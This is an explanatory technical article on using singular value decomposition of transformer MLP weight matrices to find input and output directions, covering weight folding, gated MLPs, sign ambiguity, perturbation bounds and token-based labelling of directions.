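# Singular value decomposition of MLP weights: input directions, output directions and effective rank

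## What an MLP layer computes and what singular value decomposition shows about it

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple steps and ranks them by strength. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute, apply it to the weights of language models, particularly those of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in each transformer layer. An MLP takes in information through one weight matrix and puts out its result through another. The SVD of the first matrix ranks the directions to which the MLP is most sensitive, and the SVD of the second ranks the directions it can add most strongly. Effective rank condenses such a ranking into one number, which is roughly how many of the directions matter.

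### The residual stream and the MLP formula

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The layers change that vector only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name residual stream for the running total, which at any point equals the original token embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary.

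Each transformer layer consists of attention, which moves information between token positions, followed by an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both begin with a linear map out of the residual stream and end with a linear map back into it. Interpretability researchers call these operations reading and writing. Reading the stream means only taking its dot products with fixed vectors, and writing to it means only adding multiples of fixed vectors.

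The MLP's formula, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, set it out, is

MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream vector after a normalisation step rescales it. W_in has d_ff rows and d columns, W_out has d rows and d_ff columns, and b_in and b_out are constant vectors (biases). The activation function f acts on each entry separately. Most of this work began on GPT-2, an OpenAI model family in which f is the GELU, a smooth curve that pushes negative inputs close to zero and passes large positive ones almost unchanged.

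For each hidden neuron j, the MLP takes the dot product of x with row j of W_in, adds a bias and applies f to get a single number, the neuron's activation. It then multiplies column j of W_out by the activation and adds the product to the stream. Row j of W_in therefore determines what the neuron responds to, and column j of W_out determines what it contributes. The layer sums the contributions of all d_ff neurons. Some papers call the rows keys and the columns values.

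Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT2-medium, for example, has 98,304 neurons over 24 layers, or 4,096 per layer, and a stream of width 1,024. At that ratio, if the stream has width d, a layer's two MLP matrices hold 8d² weights in total, while its four attention matrices hold 4d².

The activation function f sits between W_in and W_out, so the two matrices have to be decomposed separately. Without f, one could multiply W_out by W_in and study the product as a single matrix from stream to stream. This works for attention heads, at least for the path that carries content. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a head's value and output matrices together and decomposes the product, so each reading direction comes with its own writing direction. In an MLP, the separate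 decompositions don't pair directions this way, so the third direction of W_in need not correspond to the third direction of W_out.

Most large open models now use a variant with two input matrices:

MLP(x) = W_out ( (W_up x) ⊙ f(W_gate x) )

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Noam Shazeer tried several versions of this gated MLP in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), where he cut the number of hidden neurons to two thirds so that the three matrices would have as many weights in total as the usual two. The ordinary MLP has 8d² weights when d_ff is 4d, and the gated one has the same number when d_ff is 8d/3. The version called SwiGLU became the most widely used. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it.

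Gating makes a neuron's input directions harder to interpret, because its activation is a product of two terms, one from each input matrix. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) studies the bilinear MLP, a simplified version without f in which this effect is easiest to see. There neuron a computes (w_a · x)(v_a · x), where w_a and v_a are its rows in the two input matrices. Doubling x quadruples the activation, and flipping the sign of x leaves it unchanged. When the neuron responds depends on both rows, so a direction found in the gate matrix has to be interpreted together with the neuron's row in the up matrix.

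### Features, directions and superposition

Interpretability researchers look for the properties of the input that a model represents, such as the text being in French, the current word being a surname, or a bracket being open. They call these properties features. The working hypothesis, which Gurnee and colleagues take from earlier work on vision models, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A direction is a vector of length one, and its dot product with the stream measures how strongly the feature is present. Usage of the term "feature" varies, and Pearce and colleagues say they use it loosely for linear directions that look interpretable.

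Directions can be more useful to study than individual coordinates or neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the model's behaviour would not change, so there is no special reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. Hidden neurons are different, since f acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result. But single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

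Gurnee and colleagues ran five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons with a close counterpart in the other models. As a baseline, they repeated the search on random mixtures of neurons. In GPT2-medium, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had a correlation more than 0.5 above the baseline. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. If models trained on the same text learn similar features, which is plausible but unproven, then most of those features aren't represented by single neurons.

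One explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. For example, three unit vectors in a plane can be placed at 120 degrees to one another, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5 each. Those negative readings are interference, and an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero removes them, so three features fit into two dimensions. But if two features are present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works better when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

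Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect a lot of superposition in the residual stream. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the first 25 layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them have to pass information through it. SVD returns directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, and at most d of them in the stream, so it could not return the three vectors of the example.

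### What the decomposition says

Every real matrix W has a decomposition W = U S V^T. The columns of V are the right singular vectors v_1, v_2 and so on, the columns of U are the left singular vectors u_1, u_2 and so on, and S is diagonal, with the singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ 0 along it. The vectors within each set have length one and are mutually orthogonal. Written as a sum,

W = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

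Each term is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the input x with v_i, scales the result by s_i, and multiplies u_i by that number. The output Wx is the sum of the resulting vectors. Because the v_i are orthogonal, the component of the input along v_1 affects only the first term.

One can also build the decomposition greedily. The vector v_1 is a unit vector that W stretches the most, and s_1 is the factor by which W stretches it. Then v_2 is a unit vector that W stretches the most among those orthogonal to v_1, and each later vector is chosen the same way from those orthogonal to all the earlier ones. One can prove that the outputs W v_1, W v_2 and so on are also mutually orthogonal, though the construction doesn't require it. The singular values, listed from largest to smallest, are the matrix's spectrum. Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries,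 so the spectrum describes how that total is distributed over orthogonal directions.

The sum is much like the neuron-by-neuron view of an MLP, in which each neuron has an input vector and an output vector. But neurons apply an activation function between the two, there are more neurons than residual stream dimensions, and their vectors need not be orthogonal.

Which singular vectors live in the residual stream depends on the matrix, and it is easy to get wrong:

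| Matrix | Shape | Right singular vectors (v_i) | Left singular vectors (u_i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_in | d_ff by d | input directions, length d, in the residual stream | neuron patterns, length d_ff |
| W_out | d by d_ff | neuron patterns, length d_ff | output directions, length d, in the residual stream |

In a gated MLP, the gate and up matrices behave like W_in, and the down matrix behaves like W_out. A neuron pattern is a set of weights over the hidden neurons. For W_in, these weights determine how a step spreads its result across the neurons before f is applied, and for W_out, they determine how a step combines their activations after f is applied.

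In the table, matrices multiply column vectors from the left. In many papers and code libraries, the vector is a row and comes first, which swaps the roles of the left and right singular vectors. Gentile and colleagues use this row convention, so in their paper the left singular vectors are the reading directions.

Since d is smaller than d_ff, each matrix has at most d nonzero singular values. In a trained MLP, W_in usually has exactly d of them, so its input directions span the entire residual stream and every input direction has some effect on the neurons. Layers differ in how these directions are oriented and how unequal the singular values are.

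Let W_k be the sum of the first k terms. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to W in Frobenius norm, where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. For W_k, that distance is the square root of s_{k+1}² + s_{k+2}² + …, the squared singular values of the omitted terms. Among these matrices, W_k also minimizes the largest error that any unit input can produce, and that error is s_{k+1}. So a few terms reproduce nearly all of the matrix if the singular values fall off quickly, but a close approximation needs many terms if they are nearly equal.

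Both measures used to define "best" here treat all input directions alike. The Frobenius error corresponds to the average squared error over inputs that vary equally in every direction. Residual stream vectors on real text may not vary this way, so the matrix closest to W by these measures may not be the closest one over the inputs that occur.

### Three neurons by hand

Take a residual stream of width 2 and three neurons, with these rows in W_in:

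- neuron 1: (3, 0)
- neuron 2: (3, 0)
- neuron 3: (0, 1)

The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of W_in^T W_in, the 2 by 2 matrix of dot products between the columns of W_in. The first column is (3, 3, 0), and its dot product with itself is 18. The second is (0, 0, 1), and its dot product with itself is 1. The two columns are orthogonal, so the matrix is diagonal with entries 18 and 1, and the singular values are √18 ≈ 4.24 and 1.

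The first input direction is (1, 0), with neuron pattern (0.71, 0.71, 0). The second is (0, 1), with neuron pattern (0, 0, 1). Keeping only the first direction and its pattern sets neuron 3's input weights to zero but retains 18/19 of the total squared weight, about 95%.

The singular value of 4.24 doesn't match any single neuron's weight because SVD combines two neurons that have weight 3 and read the same direction. In general, n neurons with the same row of length a give a singular value of a√n, so nine neurons of weight 1 give a singular value of 3, the same as a single neuron of weight 3. A singular value therefore depends on both the size of the weights and the number of neurons that share a direction, and the neuron pattern is needed to distinguish many weak neurons from one strong neuron.

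How closely the neurons' input directions agree can affect the spectrum more than the size of their weights. If neuron 2's input weights change to (0, 3), its weight vector keeps the same length, but the eigenvalues become 9 and 10, and the singular values 3 and 3.16. The squared singular values still add up to 19, but the spectrum has gone from steep to nearly flat, and the strongest input direction is now (0, 1), previously the weaker one.

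Neurons that "agree" in this sense can also have weights of opposite sign. Suppose that neuron 2's input weights are (−3, 0). The singular values are still 4.24 and 1, because reversing the sign of a neuron's weights doesn't change them. With no biases and an activation function f that zeroes negative numbers, neurons 1 and 2 would never be active at the same time, because one responds to positive values along the first axis and the other to negative values. The neuron pattern, (0.71, −0.71, 0), shows this opposition, but the singular values don't, because SVD describes the matrix before f is applied.

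Finally, suppose the weight rows of two neurons are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. The singular values are √1.5 ≈ 1.22 and √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The first input direction lies halfway between the two rows and the second lies along their difference, so neither matches either neuron's row. If the two rows were genuine features, SVD would return mixtures of them instead of the features themselves.

### Where the method came from and why anyone wants it

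The approach began with other kinds of network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed in 2019 that SVD accounts almost completely for how deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no activation function between them, learn a hierarchy of concepts during training. Martin and Mahoney used the spectra of trained weight matrices to judge how well training had gone. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022), Praggastis, Brown and colleagues flattened each convolutional filter of an image classifier into a row, decomposed the resulting matrix and looked for the image features that line up with its leading singular vectors. Applying the approach to language models required a way to associate words with a direction. Dar, Geva and colleagues gave a general method in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), working mostly with GPT-2. They multiplied a weight vector by the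 model's embedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then read off the highest-scoring tokens. Earlier work by Geva and others had done this for the MLP's output columns, and Dar and colleagues extended it to the input rows and to attention. Later in 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black took the SVD of GPT-2's weight matrices and projected the singular vectors onto the vocabulary in the same way. Many of the vectors gave lists of related words.

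Singular value decomposition (SVD) needs no training and no input data, since running a standard routine on the weights gives the directions. The main alternative, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network trained to split a model's activations into features. Gentile and colleagues classify methods by these two requirements. Sparse autoencoders need both training and data, while TextSpan, an earlier method for labelling attention heads in CLIP (a model that links images and text), needs no training but does need a large set of images. Their own SVD method needs neither. They argue that using data also has drawbacks, because the explanation inherits any bias in the dataset, and autoencoders trained on similar datasets can learn entirely different dictionaries of features.

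*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* makes the same case for MLPs in the GPT-2 family and claims that SVD is orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a stand-in model. It also objects that a stand-in only approximates the original, whereas singular vectors come from the weights themselves. That's true, but even an exact decomposition can divide a matrix in ways unrelated to how the model works, as the two neurons at 60 degrees illustrate. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026), which treats each singular triple as a trigger, a write and a strength, criticizes most earlier work for using SVD to inspect weights without fairly testing whether it divides the matrix into usable parts.

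Without data, the decomposition can't show how much each step actually contributes. Gentile and colleagues observe in a footnote about attention heads that a writing direction's contribution depends on how well the inputs line up with the matching reading direction. The same holds for W_in. In the three-neuron layer, the step with singular value 4.24 passes nothing on if the stream never has a component along (1, 0), while the step with singular value 1 passes on 10 if the component along (0, 1) is 10.

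## Extracting the input and output directions from the weights

The decomposition itself is one call to a standard routine. Most of the work comes before that call, because libraries store weight matrices in different orientations, and because the normalisation layer in front of the MLP holds learned weights that belong with W_in. For an ordinary MLP the procedure is:

```
load W_in, b_in, W_out, and the normalisation layer's gain and shift
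if W_in is d by d_ff:    W_in  = transpose(W_in)
if W_out is d_ff by d:   W_out = transpose(W_out)

b = b_in + W_in @ shift          # LayerNorm only
W = W_in * gain                  # multiply column k by gain[k]
if the model uses LayerNorm:
    subtract from each row of W its mean
    subtract from each column of W_out its mean
if append_bias:   W = [b, W]     # b becomes an extra first column

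P_in, s_in, Vt    = svd(W)       # reduced form
U, s_out, P_out_t = svd(W_out)
input_directions  = rows of Vt
output_directions = columns of U
```

P_in holds the neuron patterns of W_in as columns, and P_out_t holds those of W_out as rows.

### Which way round the matrix is

PyTorch's standard linear layer stores W_in as a d_ff by d matrix, the shape for multiplying column vectors. The Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores the transpose. The interpretability library TransformerLens uses its own format, and its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documentation describes functions that convert tensors to and from the original format. In an MLP, the matrix's shape is enough to identify the layout, because d and d_ff differ and the side of length d is always the residual stream. An attention head's combined value and output matrix is d by d, so its shape doesn't show whether the left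 singular vectors are input directions, as they are for Gentile and colleagues, or output directions.

A second trap is that most SVD routines return V already transposed, as Vt. Because Vt is square, taking its columns instead of its rows gives vectors of the right dimension and raises no error. One way to catch this mistake is to check that W times the first input direction has norm s_1.

### Folding in the normalisation layer

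LayerNorm, the kind of normalisation in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. If z is the vector after the division, the neurons receive

W_in (gain ⊙ z + shift) + b_in = (W_in diag(gain)) z + (b_in + W_in shift)

The gain therefore multiplies the columns of W_in, and the shift adds to the bias. The raw and folded matrices can have quite different singular vectors. Suppose the gain is (0.2, 2) for the earlier layer of three neurons with input weights (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). The folded rows are (0.6, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, 2), with singular values 0.85 and 2, so the direction (0, 1) moves from second place to first.

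Folding the gain into the weights also puts the input directions in the coordinates of the residual stream, up to the mean and the overall scale. The right singular vectors of the raw matrix apply to the vector after the gain has rescaled it, so only those of the folded matrix can be compared fairly with output directions or token embeddings.

Because the model subtracts the mean, z has no component along the all-ones vector, so the component of a neuron's folded input weights along that vector has no effect. If it is left in, it can produce a strong singular direction along which the layer never receives any input. Subtracting each row's mean removes it and leaves at most d − 1 nonzero singular values. This step has to come after folding in the gain, because the model applies the gain after subtracting the mean.

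Something similar holds on the output side. Every later component of GPT-2 starts with its own LayerNorm, which removes whatever an MLP writes along the all-ones vector, so subtracting the mean from each column of W_out doesn't change the model's predictions. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) use this fact to speed up computation in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*. They centre the outputs of the linear layers upstream of a LayerNorm, which lets them replace the LayerNorm with the simpler RMSNorm without changing the function.

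RMSNorm divides by the root mean square and doesn't subtract the mean. In models trained with it, the all-ones direction carries information like any other, and the centring steps would remove that information from the matrix. The TransformerLens guidance for RMSNorm is to switch off both the centring and the folding of the shift. The files for Google's Gemma models store the gain as an offset from one, so the code has to add one before folding. Gemma 2 also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so the code should fold the gain of that normalisation into W_out by multiplying its rows.

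A fixed matrix can absorb every step of layer normalisation except the division. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe layer normalisation as merging into adjacent weights up to a variable scaling. At a given token, the division scales every direction by the same factor, so it doesn't change which of two readings is larger. However, a component of fixed size gives a weaker reading when the rest of the residual stream vector is long.

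### Whether to append the bias

Elhage and colleagues point out that one can simulate a bias by giving the input an extra entry that always equals one. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, do this throughout so that one procedure covers both attention heads and MLPs. They attach b_in to W_in and b_out to W_out and decompose each enlarged matrix separately. The singular steps then include the biases as well as the weights, which suits their purpose of switching steps on and off.

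The drawback is that biases now influence the directions. For example, if two neurons have input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1, so no input direction ranks above another. If each neuron also has a bias of −1, appending it gives the rows (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). The singular values are then 1.73 and 1, and the first right singular vector is (−0.82, 0.41, 0.41). The stream part of this vector points along (1, 1), which ranks first only because the two neurons share a bias.

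If the input bias is appended to the input weights, each input singular vector has d + 1 entries. Its residual-stream part then has length less than one, and the residual-stream parts of different vectors need not be orthogonal. Appending b_out to the output weights is equivalent to adding a neuron whose activation is always one. The output directions still have d entries and remain orthogonal, though their directions may change. For a list of directions in the residual stream, it's cleaner to keep the input bias as a separate vector. Many recent open models have no biases in these layers, so this mostly matters for GPT-2 and other models from that time.

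### Gate, up and down matrices

In a gated MLP, the gate and up matrices both take the normalised stream as input, so the gain goes into both. The simplest approach is to decompose the gate, up and down matrices separately and report two sets of input directions. Moving the stream along a strong gate direction changes many neurons' gates together, while moving it along a strong up direction changes many of the values that those gates multiply. Directions at the same position in the two sets, such as the third gate direction and the third up direction, have no special relation to each other.

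Stacking the gate matrix on top of the up matrix gives one matrix with 2d_ff rows, whose SVD produces a single list of input directions covering everything the layer reads. But the list depends on the relative scale of the two matrices. Doubling every entry of the up matrix and halving every entry of the down matrix leaves the layer's output unchanged, yet the up matrix then contributes four times as much to the sum of squared singular values.

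Separate decomposition also ignores each neuron's typical gate activation. A neuron whose row in the up matrix has a large norm still contributes little if its gate stays near zero. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* therefore multiplies each row of the up matrix by the neuron's average gate activation before decomposing the matrix. Computing these averages requires running the model on text.

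### Input directions as principal components of the neurons

Write w_j for the column vector of neuron j's input weights, so that row j of W is the transpose of w_j. Multiplying W by its own transpose gives a d by d matrix that is a sum over neurons:

W^T W = w_1 w_1^T + w_2 w_2^T + … , with one term for each of the d_ff neurons

Now substitute W = P S V^T, where P holds the neuron patterns. Since P^T P is the identity,

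W^T W = V S P^T P S V^T = V S² V^T

The input directions are the eigenvectors of W^T W, which is the sum of w_j w_j^T over all neurons, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues. For any unit vector v, v^T W^T W v equals the sum of (w_j · v)² over all neurons, and the first input direction is the v that maximizes this sum. Similarly, the output directions are the eigenvectors of W_out W_out^T, which is the corresponding sum over the neurons' output vectors.

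This is principal component analysis (PCA) with the neurons as data points, except that SVD doesn't subtract the mean. Each neuron is a point w_j in the residual stream, and the input directions are the axes along which these points extend furthest from the origin. If m is the mean of the w_j, the sum of the w_j w_j^T splits into the spread around m plus d_ff times m m^T. The last term can dominate. Suppose that 4,096 neurons have input vectors of length 1 in a stream of width 1,024. The squared singular values add up to 4,096, or 4 per direction on average. A mean of length 0.1 adds 4,096 × 0.01, or about 41, along its direction. The first input direction may thus show little more than a small component that all the neurons share.

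(The mean in question here is taken over neurons. It has nothing to do with the mean over a vector's entries that LayerNorm subtracts.)

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) compares W^T W, which it names the neural feature matrix, with the average gradient outer product. The latter is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input, multiplied by its own transpose and averaged over the data. On a variety of classification tasks, the two matrices had a correlation above 0.97 in the first layer. This is some evidence that, in a trained network, the directions a layer responds to most strongly are also the ones along which a small change in its input changes the output most.

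*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) treats that proportionality as a conjecture and derives an alternative from first principles. The alternative requires training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and applies to any matrix that the model uses only to multiply activations, such as W_in. Language models aren't usually trained to convergence, and the correlations come from fully connected classifiers, so neither result applies directly to a transformer's MLP.

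### Same directions, different function

The individual neurons cannot be recovered from the sum over neurons. Let Q be any d_ff by d_ff orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the hidden layer. Replacing W by QW changes the neurons' input weights, but (QW)^T QW = W^T Q^T Q W = W^T W, so the input directions and singular values stay the same. Only the neuron patterns change, from p_i to Q p_i. Similarly, replacing W_out by W_out Q^T leaves the output directions and their singular values unchanged.

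Without an activation function the two changes would cancel and the layer would compute the same thing. With one they don't, because f(Qz) generally differs from Q f(z). Two neurons and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, are enough to see it. Let the residual stream have width 2 and compare two layers on the input (1, −1):

| | Layer A: W_in is the identity | Layer B: W_in rotates by 45 degrees |
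|---|---|---|
| Singular values of W_in | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Before ReLU | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| After ReLU | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| W_out | the identity | rotates back by 45 degrees |
| Output | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

Layer A drops the negative entry, while layer B returns the input unchanged. An analysis that uses only residual-stream directions and singular values cannot distinguish these layers. Understanding what a layer does with its input also requires looking at the neuron patterns.

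Two layers can also compute the same function but have different singular vectors. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, multiplying the input weights by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves the layer's output unchanged, since ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). In the three-neuron layer, doing this to neuron 3 changes the input singular values from 4.24 and 1 to 10 and 4.24, so the neuron's input direction moves from last to first. In a gated MLP, the up row and down column of each neuron can be rescaled in the same way, whatever f is. In an ordinary MLP with GELU, the equality fails, though it nearly holds for strongly active neurons. Multiplying each neuron's input weights by the length of its output vector before decomposing removes the effect of this rescaling, but the decomposed matrix is then no longer the one the model stores.

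### Linking what a layer reads to what it writes

Each neuron pairs an input vector with an output vector. Elhage and colleagues mention neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and suggest that they may erase information from the residual stream. Decomposing the input and output weight matrices separately loses this pairing, so input direction i and output direction i have in common only their position when sorted by singular value.

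One way to relate input directions to output directions is to compare their neuron patterns. A step along input direction k changes the inputs to the neurons in proportion to p_k, and the neurons' activations contribute to output direction i in proportion to q_i. The dot product q_i · p_k measures how closely the two patterns match. Without f, a unit step along input direction k would move the output by s_i^out (q_i · p_k) s_k^in along output direction i. Even then, each output direction would usually depend on many input directions. As a baseline, two random patterns over 4,096 neurons have a dot product of typical size 1/64, or about 0.016. Among the million or so pairs in a layer of width 1,024, the largest would reach about 0.08 by chance.

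The comparison assumes that f scales all neurons alike, so it misses part of what a ReLU layer computes. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the dot products capture only the z/2 term. Suppose that two neurons have input weights (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and both write the vector (0, 1). The input pattern is (0.71, −0.71) and the output pattern is (0.71, 0.71), so their dot product is zero and the comparison shows no link. Yet the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each make one neuron fire at 3, and the layer writes (0, 3) both times. For any input with first coordinate x₁, the layer writes (0, 3|x₁|), which comes entirely from the |z|/2 terms.

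The other way is to linearise the layer at one input x. This replaces f with a separate multiplier for each neuron, equal to the neuron's activation divided by its pre-activation at x. For ReLU, the multipliers are 1 for active neurons and 0 for the rest. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix D(x), the layer becomes a single matrix W_out D(x) W_in from stream to stream, and its SVD pairs each input direction with an output direction. In the two-neuron example, the SVD pairs the input direction (1, 0) with the output direction (0, 1) at x = (1, 0), but with (0, −1) at x = (−1, 0). Each pairing is correct at its own input, but neither describes the layer in general.

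Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applies this to whole models, including gated ones. For a given text, Golden freezes the gates, the attention weights and the divisors of the normalisation layers at their computed values, then takes the derivative of what remains, which gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's input embedding and adding the results reproduces the model's output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. When Llama 3.2 3B is given "The bridge out of Marin is the", the right singular vectors of these matrices decode to tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the left ones to candidate next words such as "most" and "first". Golden also applies the method to single layers and their MLPs.

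Reproducing the output exactly at x doesn't show that Golden's matrix divides the computation in a meaningful way, because countless other matrices do the same. For example, if y is the output at x, the rank-one matrix y x^T divided by the squared length of x also reproduces y exactly. The case for Golden's matrix therefore depends on the choice of what to freeze, and there are alternatives. The ordinary derivative of f gives different multipliers, which describe how the output responds to small changes in x but don't reproduce the output itself. For a GELU neuron at pre-activation −1, freezing gives a multiplier of 0.16 and the derivative gives −0.08, so even the sign differs. In a bilinear layer, both factors are linear in x, and the formula doesn't determine which one to freeze.

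Golden states that the matrix is valid only at the input it was computed for, not at nearby inputs. Each new text therefore needs a new computation, which takes about ten seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B. Weight-based SVD was attractive because it gave a single description without any data, and this method lacks that advantage.

### Signs and near-ties

The sign of each pair of singular vectors is arbitrary, because replacing both u_i and v_i by their negatives leaves s_i u_i v_i^T unchanged. Comparisons between runs or models should therefore use the absolute value of the cosine, or flip one vector so that the dot product is positive. Flipping an input direction requires flipping its neuron pattern as well. Moving the residual stream along v_i can still activate different neurons than moving it along −v_i, so both directions need a label.

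For W_out, one can choose a more useful sign. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so if the weights in an output direction's neuron pattern are all positive, the layer can write only in the positive direction. If the weights have mixed signs, the layer can write either way, and one can choose the sign that makes the average coefficient on real text positive, so that the direction points the way the layer writes on average.

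Equal or nearly equal singular values are a bigger problem than sign ambiguity. If s_1 = s_2, rotating v_1 and v_2 within their plane and u_1 and u_2 by the same angle within theirs gives another valid decomposition, so the matrix determines only the plane each pair spans. If the values are merely close, the vectors are well defined, but small changes in the matrix can rotate them a lot. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of the diagonal matrix with entries 1.00 and 1.01 rotates the singular directions by about 32 degrees. The same change to the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2 rotates them by about 0.6 degrees.

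The singular values themselves stay put. If E is the change to the matrix and ‖E‖ its largest singular value, then no singular value moves by more than ‖E‖, a result known as Weyl's inequality, which *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) states along with its counterpart for eigenvalues. For the directions the standard result is Wedin's theorem, in the form given by *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016). Let δ be the k-th singular value of the changed matrix minus the (k+1)-th of the original. If δ is positive, then

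sin(largest angle between the old and new top-k subspaces) ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

The bound holds for both the left and right singular vectors. In the example with 1.00 and 1.01, ‖E‖ is 0.01 and δ is 0.016, so the leading direction can turn by at most 38 degrees, and it actually turns by 32. In the example with 1 and 2, δ is 1.0001 and the bound is 0.57 degrees, which matches the actual turn.

Since δ mixes the old and new spectra, one can't compute it before knowing the change. The Davis–Kahan theorem, the older counterpart for eigenvectors of symmetric matrices, has the same drawback in its usual form. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, removed it for both. For a single direction v_j their bound is

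sin(angle) ≤ 2 (2 s_1 + ‖E‖) ‖E‖ / min(s_{j−1}² − s_j², s_j² − s_{j+1}²)

where every s comes from the original matrix, and for the first or last direction only the gap on its one side counts. It is looser, allowing 1.5 degrees in the example with 1 and 2. In the example with 1.00 and 1.01 the right-hand side exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing.

In a stream of width 1,024, the singular values are close together. If they ran evenly from 10 down to 1, neighbours would differ by about 0.009, and a change with ‖E‖ = 0.01 would already exceed the gap. The bounds describe the worst case, and random rounding errors usually turn a vector by less. But further training, compression to fewer bits or a different decision about folding can all change the matrix by more than 0.01. Near-ties are a reason to doubt labels even for one fixed set of weights, because when tiny details of the matrix determine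 where two directions fall within their plane, there's little reason to expect either direction to mean something on its own.

The remedy is to group the directions that lie between clear gaps in the spectrum and report the subspace each group spans. Suppose the singular values are 1.01, 1.00 and 0.1. A change to the weights with ‖E‖ = 0.01 can turn the first two directions by tens of degrees within their plane, but it tilts the plane by less than 0.7 degrees. Yu and colleagues' theorem also covers groups in the middle of the spectrum, and depends only on the gaps at the two ends of the group.

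One can compare two subspaces of the same dimension by placing an orthonormal basis for each in the columns of matrices A and B. The matrix A A^T projects any vector onto the first subspace. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* explains that rotating the columns of A within that subspace leaves A A^T unchanged, so the difference between A A^T and B B^T is a fair measure of the distance between the subspaces. The singular values of A^T B are the cosines of the principal angles, which are all zero if the subspaces coincide. If the spectrum is smooth, with no clear gaps, any cut between groups of singular values is somewhat arbitrary, so it's safer to repeat the comparison with the cut in several places.

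## Finding out what the directions mean

A singular vector is a list of d numbers with no obvious meaning. Most researchers label it by multiplying it once by the unembedding matrix to get a list of words, which requires no input text. But the unembedding itself groups related words together, so a direction can get a sensible-looking label for reasons unrelated to the MLP.

### Turning a direction into a list of tokens

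The unembedding W_U has one row of length d for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W_U by a direction v scores each token by the dot product of v with the token's row. The label for v consists of the highest-scoring tokens, usually 10 to 50, and the lowest-scoring tokens, which are the top tokens for −v. The gain of the final normalisation layer should be folded into W_U, just as the gain in front of the MLP should be folded into W_in.

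```
W_U = W_U * final_gain           # multiply column k by final_gain[k]
scores = W_U @ v
label for +v = tokens with the 20 highest scores
label for -v = tokens with the 20 lowest scores
```

When the last MLP adds an output direction v to the stream, the model's final token scores change in proportion to these scores, apart from the rescaling by the final normalisation. The label therefore lists the tokens that v promotes and suppresses. When an earlier layer adds v, later attention heads and MLPs also read it and change their outputs in response, which the label leaves out. A direction written in layer 3 might serve only as input to layer 4, and the tokens it favours would then be a side effect.

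The method works less well for input directions. Halfway through the model, the residual stream holds information about the current token, its context and the likely next tokens, but the unembedding is designed to decode only the next tokens. For example, if an MLP detects that the text is inside quotation marks, the direction it reads may not match any set of tokens.

Dar and colleagues give a reason to expect token labels to work for input weights. They treat the residual stream as a sum of updates, each standing for a concept, and a concept as roughly a list of related tokens. On this view, a neuron's input weights act as a detector, and their dot products with the token vectors show what they detect. They tested this in GPT-2 medium by comparing the top 100 tokens of each neuron's input weights with those of its output weights. Matching pairs overlapped more than pairs shuffled within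 a layer, but only about 5% of neurons had an overlap of 15% or more. They also ran 60 movie reviews through the model. At a given position, the top tokens of the most active neurons included more of the stream's top tokens at that position than of its top tokens at a randomly chosen position. So token labels for input weights carry some information, though for most neurons the input and output labels have little in common.

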